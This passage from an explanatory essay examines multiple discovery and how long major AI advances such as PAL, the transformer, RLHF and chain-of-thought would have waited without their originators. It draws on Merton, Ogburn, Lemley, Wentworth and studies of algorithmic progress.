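# How long major AI ideas would have waited without their originators, and what simultaneous discovery implies

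## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently reach the same idea. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Historians and sociologists have long used such cases to argue about how much individual discoverers matter, since a discovery made by two people would seem not to have depended on either one. The same argument applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few ideas published between 2017 and 2022 underlie most of today's language models. How much later would those ideas have appeared without the people who introduced them? If the delay would have been short, did those people make little difference?

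A small case from November 2022 illustrates the question. Language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, were fairly good at breaking a mathematical word problem into steps, but they often got the arithmetic wrong. Two teams posted papers that month, one shortly after the other, with the same remedy. Each had the model write its steps as a short Python program and left the calculation to an ordinary computer. One team called the method PAL, for program-aided language models, and the other called it Program of Thoughts. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, PAL solved 72.0% and Program of Thoughts 71.6%. A later survey of reasoning methods, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents the two as representatives of a single approach.

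The PAL team published first, but this brought the idea forward by very little. The team also tested puzzles outside mathematics, such as counting objects of a given colour, and reused example problems from earlier work so that better examples could not explain the gain, while the Program of Thoughts team chose its own examples and added questions about company finances. Without PAL, researchers would have lacked evidence for a while that the method worked beyond numerical problems.

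The *counterfactual lag* of an advance is the time between when it appeared and when it would have appeared without its originators. For PAL, the date of the other paper gives an unusually direct estimate of this lag. Most advances have no such matching paper, so their lag has to be inferred.

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. A *singleton* is one that a single person or team makes, with no known independent counterpart. The terms come from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton (1963) pointed out that scientists, lawyers, engineers and historians had repeatedly drawn attention to multiples over the previous century and a half. Neither label is enough to establish how long the lag would have been without the originator. Rivals may have been working on a singleton and stopped when they read the published result, and the discoveries in a multiple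 may have had the same source.

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work had this person or group not done it. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, illustrates the idea in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Had the surgeon turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it, so the surgeon's true effect is smaller than 100 lives. How much smaller depends on whether a suitable substitute exists, how well they would do the job, and what good they do elsewhere when the surgeon takes it. The same applies in research, where a rival team may never turn up, may do the work less convincingly, or may use the time to discover something else.

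### Three kinds of lag

An advance has several dates, and removing its originators may shift some more than others. In an invented example, a laboratory publishes a method in January 2020 for detecting when translation software has skipped a sentence. The paper includes a convincing test, the laboratory gives away its code, and two years later most translation services use the method. Without the laboratory, a doctoral student describes the same method in a blog post in March 2020, with no experiment. A university group runs a convincing test in January 2021. Nobody releases usable code for some time, and the method becomes common only in January 2025.

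| Milestone | With the laboratory | Without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has the idea | January 2020 | March 2020 | Idea lag: two months |
| Someone shows convincingly that it works | January 2020 | January 2021 | Demonstration lag: one year |
| The method is in wide use | January 2022 | January 2025 | Adoption lag: three years |

The *idea lag* is the delay until someone else has the idea, the *demonstration lag* is the delay until someone else shows convincingly that it works, and the *adoption lag* is the delay until it is in wide use. Each lag starts at the matching milestone in the actual history, so adding the three does not give a total delay. A historian who found only the student's blog post would conclude that the laboratory hardly mattered, even though people who rely on translations waited three years longer.

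The adoption lag can be shorter than the delay in the idea itself. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists took little notice until several others found the same laws around 1900. Without Mendel, the idea would have come more than thirty years later, but its wide use might have begun at about the same time as it did.

The word-problem case also shows the difference between having an idea and demonstrating it. Earlier in 2022, the Google researchers who built the large language model PaLM had it write Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. It was less accurate this way than when it wrote out its reasoning in ordinary language, so the attempt gave nobody a reason to switch. The two November papers mostly contributed a demonstration that the idea could work.

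### What to imagine away

Every estimate of a lag depends on what one removes from history. If the PAL paper had lacked one of its authors, the others would probably have finished it with little or no delay. Without the whole team, the idea would have come from Program of Thoughts, which was about to appear. If both teams had been missing, someone could still have built on Binder, an October 2022 method in which a model answers questions about tables by writing database queries. Extending it from tables to word problems might have taken a few months.

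Removing a company has wider effects. Both teams relied mainly on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on computer code and opened to outside researchers. Without OpenAI, both papers would have had to wait for another model that wrote code well enough. The PAL team's experiments show how capable that model had to be. With an early OpenAI text model, reasoning in ordinary language beat writing programs, but with two later models in the same series, writing programs did better. The lag therefore depends on how soon another company would have offered outsiders a comparable model. Many months is a reasonable guess.

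Finally, one can remove the idea itself by supposing that nobody ever thinks of handing the calculation to a program. The lag then has no end, so the useful comparison is with the best substitute. Researchers had already tried attaching a simple calculator to language models. On GSM8K, a calculator raised Codex's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, against 6.4 points for PAL, so the substitute would have supplied roughly a third of the gain. That figure measures how much the idea was worth but not whether its originators were replaceable, and arguments about an invention's importance often confuse the two.

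Two cases from 2026 show how widely the answers can differ. In July, as Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, two papers on the same question in quantum cryptography went online three hours apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote one, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. The question concerned unclonable encryption, which encrypts a message so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. Both papers proved that an efficient form of it exists without extra assumptions. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the problem posed in the same talk earlier that month, and both papers credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

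If only one side had worked on the problem, the result would have arrived at most three hours later. Without the model, it could have taken years longer, since Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years before. The two papers have a *shared ancestry*, meaning that common people, papers, tools or rumours lie behind discoveries that look independent. Near-simultaneous publication is good evidence that neither author was indispensable, but much weaker evidence that the result would have been found without something both authors used.

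The other case concerns whole companies. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any computer can solve certain logic problems. Even removing one of these leading AI companies would have delayed the news by no more than a day.

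The right level of removal depends on the decision being made. A scientist weighing a project should imagine removing one person's work, while a government considering whether to restrict a laboratory should imagine removing the whole laboratory. Estimating a lag at one level and applying it at another leads to errors.

### Language models in brief

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the prediction. The probabilities depend on numbers called *parameters*, of which the model PaLM has 540 billion. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of text.

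*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this process takes. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Doubling both the model and the text therefore quadruples the compute. For PaLM, which was trained on 780 billion tokens, the rule gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than a typical university group can afford.

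People can adapt a trained model to a task in two main ways. In *prompting*, the user writes an instruction, often with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. *Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by resuming training on a smaller set of chosen examples. PAL and Program of Thoughts are prompting methods.

These details affect lags because they determine how many people can make a discovery. Anyone with access to a suitable model can try a new prompt in an afternoon. Few people can demonstrate an idea that requires a large training run, however many have thought of it, so its demonstration lag may be much longer than its idea lag.

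The four advances whose lags are in question differ in just this respect:

- In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a neural network design that relies on attention, a way of weighing the relevance of each word in a passage to the others.
- Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its modern form, in which a model trains on a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs.
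- In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google presented chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.
- In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, an influential early design for a tool-using agent, a language model that runs in a loop in which it chooses actions such as searches, sees the results and continues.

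### Who needs the answer, and what the rival views are

For a researcher choosing a project, the project's value depends partly on the lag. If an advance is worth V per year once people can use it, and the researcher's work brings wide use forward by L years, the gain is roughly V × L. With a lag of two weeks, the gain is about 4% of one year's value, which may still be large if V is large. This estimate is too low when later advances build on this one, because an earlier start can bring them forward too.

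Researchers can also overstate replaceability. 80,000 Hours later regretted its early, simple presentation of the idea and apologised that it might have discouraged people from taking jobs in high-impact organisations. It also rejected using the argument to excuse harmful work, because even if replaceability halves the harm a person adds, half of a large harm is still large.

A foundation with a few million dollars that hopes to steer a technology is unlikely to determine whether an idea arrives if several large companies are already pursuing it. It may be able to change the order of events, for example by having a safety technique ready before the system that needs it. In that case, getting the technique six months earlier could be the entire benefit. The foundation may also affect the form in which an idea first reaches the public. If another donor would have paid for the same work, the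 grant mainly frees that donor's money, and its effect depends on how the donor then uses it.

Whether any of this is realistic depends on which of three views is right. On one view, originators are soon replaced. Merton stated this most boldly in 1961, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles, supports Merton's conclusion. It counts papers as multiples when they independently displace the same earlier work in later citations, a looser test than having the same idea.

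The opposing view is that many originators would not have been replaced soon. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy finds it plausible that nobody else would reproduce the work in most papers and patents within two decades if it vanished from history. Clancy makes an exception for ideas that look important in advance, because these attract many competitors. The ideas most likely to face a long wait are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The wait for each of the four AI advances therefore depends largely on how promising it looked to other researchers before its originators showed that it worked.

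The third view is that someone else would soon have done the work, but that the world would have been lastingly different as a result. The difference could come from *framing*, which is the purpose, name, form and terms of access with which an idea is first presented. More generally, it could come from *path dependence*, in which early events change the later outcome and not only its date. PAL and Program of Thoughts offer little support for this view, since the field soon came to treat them as variants of one method. To establish it for a larger advance, we would have to find a difference in how the idea first appeared and show that the difference persisted after rivals caught up.

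## The view that someone else would soon have done it

"Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 article by the American sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, four astronomers found sunspots in 1611, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each discovered oxygen in 1774, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each produced a telephone in 1876. Ogburn was arguing against histories that credit progress to a few great men, and the list became the standard evidence that inventors are replaceable.

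*Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) traces the reasoning behind this view. Inherited ability in a population changes very slowly, so every generation has some people capable of inventing. Tools and knowledge change much faster, so new inventions must depend mainly on what people have to build with and what they need. In 1926 Ogburn applied this reasoning to calculus. He argued that if Newton had died, Leibniz would have discovered it, and that if neither had lived, some other mathematician would have. Leibniz's actual discovery of calculus is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is a guess because it removes both known discoverers.

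Ogburn was most confident about inventions that joined existing parts. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once. He also could not explain why the aeroplane had not come ten years earlier, beyond noting that it needed a light and powerful engine. He put such puzzles down to ignorance of the surrounding conditions, but ten years is a lot to leave unexplained when estimating how long an invention would have waited.

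A discovery can also be on Ogburn and Thomas's list even if its discoverers worked many years apart. For one result in geometry, they paired Girolamo Saccheri, who reached it in 1733, with Nikolai Lobachevsky, who reached it in 1840.

### Discoveries cut short by publication

One objection is that many discoveries have only one known discoverer. Merton replied in 1961 that many of these would have been multiple discoveries if publication had not cut rival work short. Once a result is in print, rivals drop the problem, and their unfinished work leaves little trace. Ogburn had already remarked that a list of one-time inventions would prove little, since nobody needs to invent a widely known thing again. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, quoted in Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), described starting on a set of questions, seeing that several other authors were following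 the same line, and turning to something else.

Merton also pointed to scientists' behavior. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) describes researchers who hide their early work, publish too soon to establish a claim, and fight over who was first. In one sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry was the second most common motive for their work, after curiosity. Scientists would have little reason to act this way if they believed nobody else could make their discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

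A scientist's haste to publish is weaker evidence than it seems that a rival was close, because the first to publish takes most of the credit. Even a 10% chance that a rival will publish within a year is reason enough to hurry, yet in nine out of ten such cases no rival would have published in that time. Scientists who don't hurry can also misjudge how close a rival is. Darwin held back his theory of natural selection for about twenty years, until Wallace sent him the same theory.

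A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis may be impossible to refute. Merton himself called it "apparently incorrigible", in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014). A discovery made by two people counts as a multiple, and when only one person makes it, publication is assumed to have stopped the others, so no number of singletons could count against the hypothesis. To make it testable, we have to add a deadline for rediscovery, such as ten years, and look at cases where the first discovery could not have discouraged anyone because it was secret or unread.

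Some of these cases favour Merton. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again. During the Second World War, physicists in several countries worked in secret on nuclear chain reactions. Kelly, drawing on research by Spencer Weart, describes how six teams independently found the same basic formula, while Japanese physicists came close. This is unusually good evidence because it includes a country that did not succeed. But all the teams started from the same pre-war physics and worked on a problem of obvious military importance, so the case is weak evidence about problems that few people think worth pursuing.

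Mendel's laws of heredity fail the ten-year test. His neglected paper can hardly have discouraged many rivals, yet nobody else found the laws for more than thirty years. The case is a counterexample to the general rule that someone else would soon have made a discovery, but it is compatible with the claim that someone eventually would have.

Merton's view also allowed for genius. He thought that other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. Kelly credits the physicist Lord Kelvin with a part in 30 multiples. If each had come two years later without him, to take an invented figure, the delays would add up to 60 years, so a person can be replaceable in every discovery and still make a large difference overall.

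### What simultaneous invention means for patents

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, even if they invented it independently. The usual justification is that the public would not otherwise get the invention, which is why the law excludes anything obvious to ordinary experts. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that simultaneous invention undermines this justification, because if several teams reach an invention at about the same time, the public would have had it anyway. By this reasoning, the United States, which granted about 220,000 patents in 2010, should grant very few. It should also refuse them for most important inventions, since Lemley finds that these nearly always had several inventors.

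Lemley adds that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. This is good evidence that people often reach patented ideas by themselves, but it doesn't show how quickly, since a defendant may have had the idea years after the patent holder. Lemley also cites Ogburn and Thomas as finding that inventions made by only one person are rare. They collected only inventions that several people had made independently, so they could not have found this.

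The patent cases also suggest that an originator can slow a technology's spread. In Lemley's account, the Wright brothers' aeroplane worked poorly, others soon built better ones, and the Wrights' lawsuits held those back by more than a decade. Without the Wrights, the first flight would probably have come later, but good aeroplanes might have spread sooner, in which case the adoption lag would be negative.

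Lemley tentatively defends patents on the grounds that they encourage races. Inventors may work faster for fear that a competitor will get the patent first. If so, the second team would have had less reason to hurry without the first, and the gap between the two teams would understate how long the idea would have waited without the first team.

### The argument step by step

Applied to a particular person or team, the view becomes the replaceability argument:

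1. When the originators produced the advance, other people were close to it.
2. Had the originators done nothing, at least one of those people would have carried on and succeeded.
3. The substitute would have arrived after a delay, L, and would have been about as good.
4. Later events would have been much the same, apart from the delay.
5. The originators' contribution is therefore the delay they prevented, and not the advance itself.

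Simultaneous discoveries mainly support the claim that others were close, and people can be too quick to assume that one of them would have succeeded. Kelly suggests that if both Darwin and Wallace had died early, someone else would have found natural selection, "perhaps Jean-Baptiste Lamarck". But Lamarck died in 1829, two years before Darwin set out on the voyage that led to the theory. A substitute has to be alive, be interested in the problem and have the means to solve it.

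The claim that the substitute would have been as good needs separate evidence. Even Kelly, who calls individual inventors "replaceable conduits", holds only that the general idea of an invention is inevitable. On this view, somebody was bound to make an electric light bulb, but not necessarily one with Edison's carbonised bamboo filament. Sometimes the details matter more. Of the six wartime teams that found the chain-reaction formula, only two used it in their experiments.

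What the substitute does instead also matters, as in the surgeon example from 80,000 Hours. Suppose a team publishes six months before a rival would have, and the rival drops the problem and spends those six months on something else. The team has brought its advance forward by six months and also made the rival's other work possible, so counting only the delay it avoided would understate its contribution.

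If the rival finishes anyway, the second discovery may still be useful. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a published result until somebody finds it again. A duplicate makes people more likely to notice the discovery and gives them some reason to believe it.

### What makes an AI idea ripe

People who hold this view often say that an idea was "in the air" or that the time was ripe. Lemley gives several reasons why inventors might reach the same idea at about the same time. Many people may want the same thing, or an essential input may suddenly become cheap. Inventors also build on the same earlier steps and share much of the same knowledge. In AI, the corresponding conditions are faster chips, shared data, open papers and many competing teams.

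Cheaper computing can make an old idea practical for many people at about the same time. Suppose a convincing experiment costs $1.6 million, a typical university group can spend $100,000, and the cost halves every two years. The idea may be well known but out of reach for these groups for eight years, after which dozens of them can try it at once. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who helped introduce attention in 2014, has described it as a nearly obvious idea that became practical once chips were fast enough.

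Shared data and open papers give many teams the same starting point. The PAL and Program of Thoughts teams, for example, only had to combine a published prompting method with a model that wrote good code. Results on the public set of word problems also drew everyone's attention to the same failures in existing methods.

The number of teams then determines how much any one of them matters. If each team independently has a 5% chance of finding an idea in a given year, the chance that at least one of n teams finds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Removing one of 20 teams lowers this chance from 64% to 62%, while removing one of two lowers it from about 10% to 5%. Merton worried about this when considering research funding. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried, so they cannot tell how many teams are needed. A funder that supports only one team to avoid duplication may turn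 a nearly certain discovery into an unlikely one.

Real teams are not fully independent, since they read the same papers and can make the same mistakes. If all 20 teams are using an approach that cannot work, the twentieth adds almost nothing, while an outsider with a different approach may be very hard to replace. *Is Science Inevitable?* also finds that multiples are not independent events.

The need for specialised tools can limit how many teams work on a problem, even a famous one. Whitty gives the example of a student who in 1998 proved a well-known conjecture in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, using methods that only a small, closely connected group had mastered. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely. AI ideas that need a very large training run may also be within reach of only a few teams.

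Whitty also objects to using "the time was ripe" as a complete explanation. One can say it of any discovery after the fact. A better explanation names the missing part and the date when it became available. Even after that date, the discovery may take a long time. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann laid out a route to the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Whitty calls the proofs inevitable after Riemann, but it took 37 years before two mathematicians independently completed them in 1896.

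Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 RLHF paper, takes a similar view of technology in general. In an online exchange in early 2023, he said he tends to think that "fundamentals matter more", while his critic saw events as more contingent and random. The critic had credited a single product launch with a large increase in AI investment. Christiano replied that one could make similar claims about the founding of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the success of transformers and much else, and that these effects would add up to far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

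Christiano later pointed out a flaw in this reply. Independent effects partly cancel, because some raise investment and others lower it. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total change is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. A single event can therefore change investment by billions of dollars even if no single event determines the overall course.

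## The view that particular people changed the course

The opposing view is that some advances would have come many years later without the people who made them. Its supporters accept that simultaneous discoveries happen, but they doubt that the famous lists of them show how often. They also point to discoveries that apparently had no rival.

### What lists of multiples leave out

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples, and Merton later found 261. Neither number shows how common multiples are, because neither comes with a count of the discoveries that only one person made. The 148 would be most of a pool of 200 important discoveries, but less than 1% of a pool of 20,000. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), raises the same objection.

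The lists of simultaneous discoveries may also treat loosely similar things as the same. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple as two or more people independently expressing a "similar" theory or invention, which leaves open how similar they must be. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that inventions listed under one heading were often different.

According to a passage by Ogburn and Thomas quoted on Kevin Kelly's website, The Technium, four scientists independently formulated the conservation of energy in 1847. Under this law, energy can change form but the total stays the same. The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) question whether the discoverers all found the same thing. The discoverers described their findings differently, and the word "energy" came into use for the conserved quantity only rather late. In 1959, Thomas Kuhn counted 12 pioneers. *Kuhn Revisited*,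 a July 2026 conference talk, expands the group to 20 and credits them with grasping "essential parts" of the concept. With so many people holding parts of the idea, losing any one of them might have mattered little. But someone still had to put the parts together, and we can't tell from the number of pioneers how many would have done so.

The economist Don Patinkin suggested a stricter test in 1983, crediting people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work. This rules out anyone who wrote down a formula only in passing.

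Even a genuine simultaneous discovery doesn't show how many other people were close to making it. In the discussion under *Leading The Parade*, an essay on whether famous discoverers made a difference, one reader doubts that more than about five people of Newton's time could have invented calculus. The reader adds that nobody else published on natural selection between Darwin and Wallace's joint announcement and *On the Origin of Species* more than a year later. That gap is weak evidence that few others were close, since a third discoverer would have had little reason to publish a theory that two others had just announced.

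### The search for discoveries nobody else was near

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked users of an online forum which scientific advances were most ahead of their time. He suggested adjusting for the pace of research, so that being ten years ahead in the twentieth century would count about as much as being fifty years ahead in ancient Greece. One answer was Alan Turing's portable device for scrambling speech, built in 1944, which reportedly had no equivalent for more than a decade. The British government kept it secret, so it had no influence.

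Another user pointed out that a long wait can mean that nobody was looking. For example, if you divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts, the dividing lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Mathematicians overlooked this result, known as Morley's theorem, for about 2,000 years, and it would not have mattered much if they had continued to overlook it.

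In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked a similar question, reasoning that people who want their research to make a difference should study singletons. Wentworth's first candidates were Claude Shannon's information theory, Albert Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. Readers proposed many more, and others soon identified rival discoverers for some of them. One reader proposed the discovery of the faint radio glow left over from the early universe, but a group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it.

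General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is harder to classify. David Hilbert reached its final equations at nearly the same time as Einstein in 1915, which looks like simultaneous discovery, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had published from 1907 onwards. The delay would have been short if Einstein had stopped work in the autumn of 1915, but it could have been decades if he had never started.

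Wentworth thinks such cases are uncommon. *Leading The Parade* compares most famous scientists to someone walking at the front of a parade that would have followed the same route anyway. It argues that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon without their discoverers. The wait would probably have been short if someone else made the discovery earlier or at the same time, or if it came soon after a necessary tool or piece of data became available. Wentworth suggests that even ten years may be near the most that anyone has brought a discovery forward, but knows of no systematic study.

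### Two inventions from Bell Labs

Wentworth's favourite contrast is the transistor, a small device that amplifies or switches electrical signals. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one in the late 1940s at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. They had worried that researchers at Purdue University would beat them to it, and within months their colleague William Shockley came up with a different design. Wentworth concludes that the inventors were only slightly ahead. Shockley's design is weak evidence for this, because he worked in the same laboratory and knew what his colleagues had done. The work at Purdue is better evidence, though the inventors may have overestimated how close Purdue was to a transistor.

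Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, is Wentworth's example of the opposite. The theory measures how much information a message carries and how much a noisy line can deliver. In the 1920s Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, also at Bell, had studied how fast a line could carry signals, and Hartley had measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon also took into account how likely each message was. If symbol i has probability pᵢ, the average information per symbol, in bits, is

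H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives only 0.47 bits, because the result is usually no surprise, and a long record of its tosses can be compressed to about 47% of its length.

Shannon's more surprising result was that a noisy line can carry messages with errors as rare as anyone likes, without its speed falling to almost nothing. Suppose a line flips 10% of its bits at random. Sending each bit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and sending it five times cuts the rate to 0.9%, but each added repetition slows the line down. Shannon proved that better codes can make errors on this line as rare as anyone likes at any rate below 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 useful bits per bit sent. The same limit applies whether the bits represent speech, pictures or Morse code.

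According to Wentworth, the foundations for Shannon's theory had been available for about 20 years, nobody else had made much progress, and no new tool or demand explains why it came when it did. Without Shannon, it would probably have taken decades. Readers replied that others had been closer than Wentworth suggested. During the war, Turing had measured the weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, in a unit called the ban. He did not develop a theory of communication, so by Patinkin's test he was not a co-discoverer.

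Shannon's own paper contains stronger evidence against Wentworth. In it, Shannon notes that Norbert Wiener and others had independently developed a similar formula for the capacity of a line with one common kind of noise. The formula was therefore a multiple discovery, but the proof that good codes exist apparently was not. The war had also greatly increased the demand for secure and reliable communication. A lag of decades seems too long for the formula. Decades are possible for the proof, but roughly five to ten years is a more reasonable guess because Wiener and others were already working on the subject.

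### The Mendel problem

It is unusually easy to measure how long Mendel's laws of heredity would have waited without him. Mendel crossed pea plants and found that a trait could vanish in one generation and reappear in about a quarter of the next, which suggested that parents pass on separate units of heredity. Anyone who had a garden and knew some arithmetic could have done the same experiments centuries earlier.

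Others took 34 years to find Mendel's laws again. That delay measures the idea lag directly, but only because hardly anyone had noticed his paper, which also limited its effect. When a discovery is accepted, its discoverer may have had a large effect, but no one can observe how long rivals would have taken without the publication. The lags that are easiest to measure therefore tend to belong to discoveries that had little effect.

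A discovery that stayed out of sight for years and proved valuable as soon as people saw it would break the tie. The work of the French mathematician Évariste Galois comes close. When he died in 1832, he left a theory of which equations can be solved with ordinary arithmetic and roots. It was not published until 1846, and mathematicians then developed it into group theory, a central part of modern algebra. Nobody else published the theory in those 14 years, and few people had read enough of it to be discouraged from working on the problem themselves. Without Galois, the theory would therefore have waited at least 14 years, and possibly much longer, since its publication ended any chance of seeing when someone else would find it.

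Secret methods can provide similar evidence. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, told others what he saw but not how he made his lenses. Other lens makers took decades to match his microscopes, even though they knew such microscopes were possible. Without him, they would not have had that knowledge to encourage them.

Rivals' reactions to an idea are also evidence of how close they were to it, because people who had nearly reached it should recognise it when they see it. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein published it in 1905. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson argues that neither made Einstein's conceptual leap even after reading the paper, and estimates that someone else would have needed at least ten more years. However, this evidence covers only the known rivals, and a younger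 physicist might have reached the theory before them.

For recent discoveries, the best evidence of how long an idea would have waited without its originator would be other researchers' dated drafts, notebooks and code. If several of them had written down the main idea the month before publication, the wait would have been short. It would probably have been long if many capable people were working on the problem and none of their files contains the idea.

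### Why AI might depend on a few groups

Many of the strongest historical cases date from when there were few scientists. In *A Feeling for the Organism*, his piece in the London Review of Books on a biography of Barbara McClintock, Nicholas Wade argued that individuals matter much less now. He thought the foundations of physics might have come 50 or 100 years later without Newton, but that modern researchers are so numerous that two groups often make the same discovery within weeks. McClintock is an awkward example for this argument, because she found in the 1940s that some genes move within chromosomes, and most geneticists did not accept it for at least another decade.

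AI also has many researchers, yet a few companies have produced many of its main advances. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the origins of 26 innovations used in ten of the largest language models of the time. They include the transformer, RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. Google originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. Some individuals also stand out. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, wrote two papers alone and co-wrote four others, and these six papers account for nine of the innovations.

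These figures overstate the case for two reasons. Cottier and colleagues left out innovations that came only from universities, such as Adam, a widely used training method. They also credited each innovation to the earliest paper they could find, even where several papers had introduced similar ideas, which makes every innovation look like a singleton.

A newer count that includes universities, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Companies produced 29 of them and universities seven. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Important methods can also come from companies with less computing power than their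 largest competitors, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek as an example.

A shortage of computing power does not fully explain why universities produced so few of these innovations. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 needed no more computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The transformer's experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. Many outsiders could have run such experiments if they had thought of them. However, Barnett counts only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used much more computation.

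The gains are also concentrated in a few innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much less computation language models needed in 2023 because of better methods, and could account for a 3,360-fold saving. Replacing the older LSTM network, which reads text one word at a time, with an early transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the saving on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The estimate extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Whether another design could have replaced the transformer is disputed separately.

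In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. A group with little computing power would have seen a smaller benefit and might have had less reason to pursue the design.

The balance between model size and amount of training text shows how long a field can overlook something that later looks obvious. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that put too much computation into larger models and too little into more text. Researchers at DeepMind did not correct it until March 2022, although every company training large models had a financial reason to find the mistake sooner. Few could have run DeepMind's experiments, which by Barnett's estimate took about 10²³ operations. But later researchers traced the error partly to leaving out some of the model's parameters, which others could have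 noticed with much less computation.

Some ideas take even longer to spread. Warp specialization, which gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a graphics chip, dates from February 2014, and DeepSeek used it in the model it released in December 2024. The field did not necessarily overlook it for all of those eleven years, since other programmers may have used it in between and training may not have needed it earlier. Still, delays like these make it risky to assume that someone will combine the available parts as soon as they can.

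The intermediate view, that even a short lag can leave lasting differences, also came up in the discussion of *Leading The Parade*. One reader gave the example of two engine designs that do the same job. Whichever spreads first gains from accumulated experience, so the other may never catch up, even if it was invented only slightly later. If electric cars had taken the lead before petrol cars, they might have kept it. With such path dependence, the size of the lag would be a poor guide to the size of the effect. Wentworth agreed that people could have a large influence in this way and asked for historical examples of people doing so on purpose.

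## How often the same idea is found twice

Several researchers have taken a whole set of discoveries and counted how many had a second discoverer, which the famous lists of multiples don't do. The published shares range from 0.02% to more than half. They differ so widely mainly because the studies cover different kinds of discovery and allow different amounts of time between the first discovery and the second.

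### Counting papers

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. As Clancy reports, 63% said that someone else had published their result first at least once, and 16% said more than once. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that a typical project was half finished, which puts the chance of being beaten to publication over a whole project at about 2.5%.

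The survey's answers are somewhat inconsistent. A scientist with a 2.5% risk on each project would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once, and most respondents had probably finished fewer. The 2.5% may be too low because scientists who dropped a project after a rival published would no longer have called it current, and people may have inflated the 63% by remembering a loosely similar paper as the same result.

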